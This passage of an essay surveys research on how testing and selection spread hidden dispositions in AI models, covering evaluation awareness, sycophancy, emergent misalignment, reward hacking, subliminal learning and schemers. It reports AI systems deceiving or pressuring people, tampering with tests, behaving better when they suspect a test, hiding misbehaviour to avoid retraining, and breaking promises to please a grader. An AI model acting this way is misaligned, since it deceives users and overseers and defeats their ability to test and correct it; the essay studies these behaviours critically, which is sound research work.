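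Realistic tests can be risky, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. The precaution is sensible, but it removes one of the conditions under which testers saw the behaviour.

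Finally, a model may behave differently because it suspects a test. This comes closest to what Santos-Grueiro describes, although his theorem doesn't require suspicion. The program in his simulation had no concept of a test and took the shortcut because guardrails were sparse. Whether a model would gain by behaving better under observation is a separate question about motives, and the behaviour would be equally hard to detect either way.

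### Suspecting a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is now common, meaning that models can tell or tend to suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

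Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The laboratory Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

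The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and reject the idea, or accept it and carry on as before. Anthropic also reports a narrower measure for the same model, the share of audit transcripts in which the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or by how much. cheema argues that testers need "evaluation invariance", which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

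Testers would also have to know how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one. If suspicion is as common in ordinary use as in tests, it can't by itself make the model behave differently in the two. Mythos 5 certainly had false suspicions. AISI's researchers reran its hacking exercise in simulated form, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as in the original incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If this suspicion had any effect, it gave the model an excuse to behave worse. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

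Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested the effect of suspicion more directly. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

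A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 produced a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A gatekeeper who saw only the runs with that line would have thought that Fable 5.2 rarely took shortcuts. The author calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and compares the models in a single environment. The added line also gives the model a clue about what the test measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears.

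Other evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI says that such suspicion has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with it. So the effect can be large or negligible, and can make a model look better or worse than it is. A high rate of evaluation awareness is a reason to measure the effect, but it doesn't establish that a model is hiding anything.

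Gatekeepers already face the ambiguity that Santos-Grueiro describes. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either training improved them or they recognised the test. Both explanations predict the same good results, so repeating the test won't show which is correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

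### What customers can judge

Customers, like testers, help decide which models spread, but they can favour only qualities they can recognise. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can inspect before a purchase, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot readily judge even afterwards.

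| Type of quality | When the buyer can judge it | Ordinary example | Example in an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying | The colour of a coat | Price |
| Experience | After using the product | The taste of tinned fish | Whether its code runs; whether its tone is pleasant |
| Credence | Not even then, without costly expert help | Whether a car really needed the repair | Whether its summary left out something important |

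Whether a quality is a credence quality depends on the checks that the buyer is able and willing to make. A doctor can judge medical advice that a patient has to take on trust, and a patient can pay for a second opinion. Observability in general depends on the observer's checks in the same way.

Customers put strong pressure on developers over price and tone but much less over the accuracy of summaries, because a customer who never learns of an omission has no reason to switch to another model, however much they want accuracy. Boudry and Friederich draw a comparison with airlines. Passengers can't judge how well an airline maintains its planes, so for them maintenance is also largely a credence quality, one that buyers can't assess even after they have used the product. They can still respond to poor maintenance because crashes are public and investigators find out what caused them. When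 a model leaves a warning out of a report, there is no comparable evidence to investigate.

Users do have the advantage of numbers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen 500 times a week. Someone would probably notice an obvious failure at that rate, but bad advice that looked good could go without any complaints.

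### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and at first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained more fully how the update had passed OpenAI's checks.

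OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it while OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

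The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By the definition above, the trait was observable before release, since it almost certainly affected both the ratings and the testers' impressions. The automated tests don't seem to have picked it up. The trial probably did, but the results were misleading because approval of a flattering model looks just like approval of a helpful one. The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify it. OpenAI had evidence of the trait but didn't recognise it as such, and gave too little weight to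 what the testers had noticed.

GPT-4o's sycophancy is therefore a poor example of a disposition that nobody could have seen. It also differs from the Dalmatians' uric acid, which did not help the dogs get chosen. If users liked the update because it flattered them, flattery helped it pass. In Sober's terms, there was then selection for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published model guidelines explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's wish for a franker model did not determine what it released, but could have if the company had trusted its testers.

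The trait soon became obvious once people used the model. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when ratings look good. The change was probably easier to notice because it was sudden, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each update, they would have had no such comparison, and many might have just enjoyed the praise.

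## What ties hidden dispositions to chosen traits in AI models

Dalmatians probably got their uric acid defect along with their spots because the genes for the two traits sit close together on a chromosome. For hidden dispositions to pass to later AI models along with chosen traits, some other mechanism must link them. One possible mechanism is that the same weights produce all of a model's behaviours, so training that changes one behaviour may change others. Another is that developers build new models from the weights, outputs and training data of old ones, and may carry over more than they intend.

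### Narrow training, broad effects

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked of taking over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. A model is misaligned if it is disposed to act against the intentions of its developers and users. The team called this misalignment emergent because the training data contained nothing like it.

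Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, then tested twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted only the misalignment that the insecure code added. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it both times, and three others showed it once. One prompt began a sentence about someone who had betrayed the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat to hunt the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

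The models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have separated the two, preventing the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the right moment to stop by testing for misalignment throughout training, and a developer without such a test would have had no reason to stop.

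Training on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. More surprisingly, *Position* (2026), a paper critical of this research, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% with data that was merely odd, expressing unusual aesthetic tastes or a liking for scatological content. Another team had got about 4% with deliberately bad code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when researchers retrained them on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the team controlled for answer length.

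So the effect is real, but its size varies widely and nobody can yet predict it well. The sceptical results make it less dramatic but no easier for gatekeepers to handle. If harmless oddities in the data can also shift a model's behaviour elsewhere, developers can't protect themselves just by removing malicious examples. They also can't learn much from a single misalignment score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

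### From cheating to sabotage

No company sets out to teach its model to write insecure code. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary development, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check a program.

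According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints on how to game the scoring, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and became more inclined to deceive and sabotage. The hints made the experiment less natural, but the environments were real, and the scoring program rewarded cheating only because it misclassified it as good work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, in models that reason step by step before answering.

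Anthropic's model also behaved differently after more training on human feedback. It was then misaligned in some contexts but not others.

### Repairs that hide the problem

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in three common remedies, one of which is diluting bad data with good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and separately on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. Then they asked the models ordinary questions, first without and then with a cue from the bad data. The cue was a mention of fish or the sea for the recipes, and an instruction to format the answer as Python for the code.

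| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

Even a training mix with 5% insecure code left some misalignment that the cue could bring out. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards did not remove it either, as models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code.

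Suppose a developer finds emergent misalignment with the standard questions, adds good data, and asks the same questions again. The rate of misaligned answers falls to nearly zero, so the developer approves the model. The repair has turned an observable disposition into a hidden one, but the developer has every reason to think it worked. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misbehaviour even when a cue was present. But real training data is also a mixture, and any bad examples that slip in will be a small part of it.

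The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions in the training examples so that the bad behaviour becomes acceptable, for instance by having the user ask for insecure code. Anthropic has used it in training its models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions worded like the inoculating ones could still trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. This problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

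### Why bad traits come in clusters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for the link between insecure code and world domination, which seem to have little to do with each other. In its first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate all kinds of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to.

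On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Competent, honest programmers don't slip security holes into other people's code, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. It also becomes more likely to do other harmful things, because traits that occur together in the people and stories the model learned from also occur together in the model.

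This would explain why inoculation works as well as it does, since writing insecure code for someone who asked for it is not a sign of malice. It might also explain the finding in The Decoder's headline, because a model that cheats after a strict warning against cheating looks like a worse character than one that cheats without a warning. The account also covers harmless cases. Models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names have claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might have.

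Some evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that makes the model more misaligned when they strengthen it and less so when they weaken it. Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so some of the dispositions that accompany a chosen trait seem to depend on the model developers start with.

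Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn to misbehave on the training topic alone, but training had to include a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances to the model. The two explanations are compatible, since general misalignment may be easy to learn because the model already has a concept of a bad character.

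Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They also warn that researchers may find it easiest to interpret the internal patterns a model keeps from its first phase of training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

If they are broadly right, gatekeepers are better placed than the Dalmatian breeders, who could not have guessed from a dog's spots what was in its urine. A developer can ask what kind of person would behave as the training examples do, then test the model for that person's other habits. Good traits may also occur together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded truthfulness, risk awareness and similar traits in realistic situations, and OpenAI says this improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

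### What a reward carries along

Reinforcement learning resembles breeding more closely than other kinds of training do, because it produces many variants and favours some of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation applies to it exactly. Their population consists of answers rather than models. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If T is the average level of the trait in the model's answers, one step changes it by

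ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The equation does not divide by average fitness because the average of ω is always 1. It needs no mutation term for traits like flattery, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model gives it. If answers with the trait tend to earn more reward, training will usually make them more likely, so the trait will spread even if the scoring program does not score the trait itself.

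Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation where a hidden quality determined the reward. A second trait had no effect on the reward but tended to accompany high quality, and it spread. When they made the trait accompany low quality instead, it declined.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. After training, they gave it only wrong suggestions. The model followed almost all of them if the suggestions during training had been right at least half the time. If those suggestions had been right a quarter of the time or less, or if training had included no suggestions, the wrong ones had almost no effect.

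Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because the reward did not explicitly target agreement with the suggestions. By Sober's stricter standard it probably wasn't hitchhiking, because copying the suggestions helped the model earn the reward. A model that is bad at arithmetic and must choose among four options will do better by copying a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing. There was therefore selection for copying, as there probably was for flattery in GPT-4o. The harm appears only when the suggestion is wrong, and a tester who used the same mixture of suggestions as the training would mainly have seen the scores improve.

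Another of their experiments comes closer to true hitchhiking. They tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it learned to solve word problems. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally strengthened, those that accompanied wrong answers generally weakened, and the rest changed little. The equation's estimates of each change had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. The equation can't forecast a whole training run, however, because calculating ω requires the model from after each step.

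Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, is aimed more at forecasting. Researchers at Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, wrote it with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and check it on several training set-ups.

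The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, because a trick that works in only one environment earns reward only there. One such general strategy is to work out what the scoring program rewards and do that. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, had already suggested that variety encourages this strategy. Developers vary the training so that models can handle many tasks. If the prediction is right, that choice also affects which other traits spread, whether or not anybody has considered them.

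### Teachers and students

Emergent misalignment and reward hacking change a single model. For a disposition to become common in later models, it also has to pass from one model to the next. Copying or fine-tuning the old model's weights passes it on easily, but it is less obvious whether a new model picks it up from training only on the old model's outputs.

Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal learning* (2025), reported that one model can pass a trait to another through outputs that never mention it. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before. The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models, so it depends on a shared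 starting point. This is probably because training the student to imitate the numbers pushes its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, and when both models have the same original weights, that direction affects the student's preference for cats as well as its numbers.

The effect may also depend on how developers fine-tune the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of parameters to add to them. A setting called the rank determines how many parameters are added. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9% of answers about a favourite animal contained the word "wolf" before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 50% at rank 32 but only about 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained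 all the weights instead. It also largely disappeared, with the share falling from 50% to 13%, when they removed the standing instructions that the student had received during training.

These results make it unlikely that subliminal learning passes traits from one generation of a company's main models to the next. A successor with fresh weights doesn't share a starting point with its predecessor, and a developer who updates all the weights of an existing model may not see the effect at all. Transfer is more plausible at firms that fine-tune a popular base model, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's service, whose method isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those results depended on LoRA. Nief and colleagues tested mostly animal preferences and didn't establish whether more serious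 traits behave the same way.

Most training on another model's outputs is not this subtle, and the outputs contain far more than numbers. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how developers have a model solve problems, keep the answers and reasoning that succeeded, and train the next model on them. Developers choose these texts for their correct solutions, but the texts also reflect how the old model behaves. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model acquired its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a fondness for some target survived filtering by language models that had been told what to remove. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the cat experiment, warns that such traits may stay hidden until something triggers them,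 or appear in one student but not another.

Traits can also pass between models through public text, without shared weights or a deliberate decision to reuse outputs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in the training text influence how a model later behaves, and that further training weakens this influence without removing it. People write constantly about how Claude and ChatGPT behave, and later models learn from this writing. Boudry and Friederich expected the mixing of lineages to weaken selection. Mixing can indeed separate traits that used to occur together, but it can also bring one company's traits into another company's models.

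### When models help to build models

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to a September post that used ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's broader AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

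Most of that code probably carries no disposition. A program that moves data between machines, for example, doesn't make the next model less candid. But writing example answers, designing training environments and judging which attempts deserve a reward all determine what the next model learns. Suppose a model tends to overlook missing bad news in reports, and its developer uses it to grade its successor's reports. The successor will earn full marks for leaving bad news out. The fault can persist even if the two models share no weights, and the people who read the scores will see nothing wrong.

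As models do more of this work, the result depends more on their judgement, and people examine less of the work directly. Human supervisors can still check samples, change the instructions or have a different model do the grading, but they are most likely to do so for faults they already know about.

### Breaking the links

Dalmatians' spots were linked to high uric acid for centuries, and breeders could separate the two only by crossing Dalmatians with another breed and waiting for the right puppies. AI developers might break a similar link within a few weeks, because they can stop training early, penalise a trait, replace part of the data, or start again with fresh weights.

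Soubki and colleagues suggest reducing the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This requires a score for the trait, so it can't be used on a disposition that nobody measures. Training a new model from scratch needs no such score and removes everything stored only in the old weights. But it doesn't fix faults in the data, environments or graders if the developer reuses them, and developers usually keep whatever has worked.

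Forethought expects developers to have little trouble overriding behaviour that is narrow and easy to notice, since they can create training data against it, but thinks broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. Delay can make correction harder. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases a shortcut became more common while the model's normal score stayed the same or improved. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

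*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that uses the link between detectable and undetectable cheating to help developers prevent both. An automatic monitor spots cheating during training. Penalising the cheating it catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't catch, so the method instead confines whatever the model learns from the detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes when training ends. In experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had no way of detecting, while the model still learned its task. The method has been tested only on small models with simple monitors, and it works only if the monitor catches some of the cheating.

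## When escaping notice is itself rewarded

If training penalises only the cheating that a monitor catches, a model that cheats undetected keeps its reward, so escaping detection helps the cheating spread. The Dalmatians' uric acid defect, by contrast, did not itself make breeders more likely to choose a dog.

A neutral hitchhiker, like the uric acid defect, is a disposition that has no effect on whether its bearer passes the gate. A favoured disposition helps its bearer pass. In Sober's terms, there is selection of both but selection for only the favoured one. His test with the heart distinguishes them by whether the model would pass less often without the disposition, with everything else unchanged. If a firm picks the model that leaves bad news out of its reports because the model is cheap, the habit is neutral. If managers mark sample reports and favour cheerful ones, the habit is favoured,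 because the same model without it would get lower marks.

A favoured disposition can't be completely hidden, because it has to change the results to help. But gatekeepers see only that the results are better, and may attribute the improvement to something else, as OpenAI did when users liked the flattering GPT-4o.

A neutral hitchhiker stops spreading once developers break its link with the trait they selected for, but a favoured disposition tends to come back after correction because each new round of selection at the same gate rewards it again.

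The argument that gatekeepers can't control what they can't observe requires only neutral hitchhikers. It would still hold if the stronger claim, that gates favour dispositions which mislead gatekeepers, turned out to be false.

### Different motives, same score

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model, which applies the idea of selection to cognitive patterns inside a single AI. They define a cognitive pattern as any computation in the AI that influences its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach out whenever it sees rubbish. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns whose actions led to reward, so patterns gain or lose influence through the behaviour they cause.

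Their main example is a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by impressing a second model that scores its work. High reward gives a pattern influence over the released model, and that influence in turn affects what happens in the world. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three sorts of motive that could all earn the maximum reward:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to be selected for its own sake.
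- Schemers want something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, so they perform well in training as a means to it.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrow motives, such as passing the tests in one kind of task and flattering the user in another, which together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Reward alone can't separate these motives, although they could lead to very different behaviour after release. A model with the motive developers intended may even score worse. If some tests contain mistakes, a model that writes whatever passes them will score higher than one that writes correct code.

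Developers also examine finished models and change the training if they dislike what they find. For instance, they could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the model wants | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Accepts, and so exposes itself |
| To be selected and keep its influence | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| Something that selection makes possible | Refuses, for the same reason |
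| A patchwork of narrow things | Depends on which motives the offer engages |

A developer who discarded every model that accepted would remove the plain reward-seekers and keep any schemers competent enough to refuse. Schemers might still give themselves away, for example by mistaking a test for a real opportunity. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that developers will notice most fitness-seekers at first, because a model that cares only about the current task has no reason to wait for a better moment to misbehave. But a model that wants to stay in use might hide its own misbehaviour, and that of other copies, so that developers don't withdraw or retrain them all.

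Researchers disagree about how likely each of these motives is. One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, so there are far more possible schemers than possible reward-seekers. Critics object that counting possible motives proves nothing unless we know which ones training tends to produce. Similarly, people asked for their favourite number usually name a small one, even though there are far more numbers above a thousand than below ten.

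Mallen and Shlegeris build part of this objection into their model, in which a motive's likelihood depends on both how well it scores and how readily training produces it. The considerations they list on the second point conflict. One general motive may take up less of a network than a large patchwork of narrow ones. But a schemer has to reason from a distant goal to the task, whereas a model that pursues reward directly skips that step, and narrow habits are quicker still. Mallen and Shlegeris add that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded.

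In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training is varied enough.

### What o3 learned to please

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader (the scoring program) rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They consider a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

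To teach the model what the grader rewarded, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that presented this information as fact. Simply telling the model would not have worked well, because it might have disbelieved the claim or suspected a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the information, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

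One new belief would still leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted style f while a rival authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. They then measured

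gap = (how often the first copy used f) − (how often the second copy used f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* checks its method on models whose habits were already known. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. The paper reports an average gap of 86 percentage points in the one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

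The team then examined four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the others.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

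| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When both versions believed that honesty earned reward, the later one broke its promise less than half as often, so a gatekeeper who tested them under that condition would have preferred it. But the later version's honesty depended far more on that belief than the earlier version's did. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

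This disposition is hard to see in ordinary tests, even if the model isn't trying to hide it. In one test, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Without the stray data, it would presumably have given an odd number and looked obedient.

The growth of the gap suggests that training favoured reward-seeking, but later versions were also more capable, so the gap could have grown as a by-product of something else. Højmark and colleagues considered several such explanations, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, but found none adequate. They also cite more direct evidence from Anthropic. Steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned in training, so attending to the grader seems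 to have helped the model succeed in that case.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They are also weak evidence about the o3 that customers used, which had further training. But they show that training for ability alone can produce a model that breaks promises when it thinks this will earn reward. This is evidence that training can favour such a disposition, but not yet that the disposition is favoured at release.

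### Harris's theorem

If misleading evaluators does help a model pass, Harris shows where selection could lead over many generations. In his model of self-designing AIs, a design's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to it. Every design has some level of capability, c, and some strategy for deceiving evaluators, d. Its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

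Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. These copies preserve a good design when its other successors turn out worse. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest value any line of designs can reach.

Suppose capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2. Designs can combine any level of one with any level of the other, so the highest possible fitness is 12. As average fitness approaches 12, capability's contribution must approach 10 and deception's must approach 2. Even a small reward for deception therefore eventually drives it to its maximum, even if capability is rewarded far more.

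Much of this follows from how Harris sets up the sum, which assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability, that designs inherit the two separately, and that AIs and humans don't adapt to each other. If evaluators penalised all deception, the contribution f_D would be highest for a design that never deceived, and the same theorem would predict honesty. The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes.

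Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. He thinks this could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though he expects reward hacking to continue. The experiments on o3 suggest that this remedy has limits. An automated grader scored the model during training, and the model increasingly put satisfying that grader ahead of keeping its promise to a supervisor.

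### Eicher's simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies how far imperfect tests can misdirect selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores are more likely to pass their beliefs on to the next generation.

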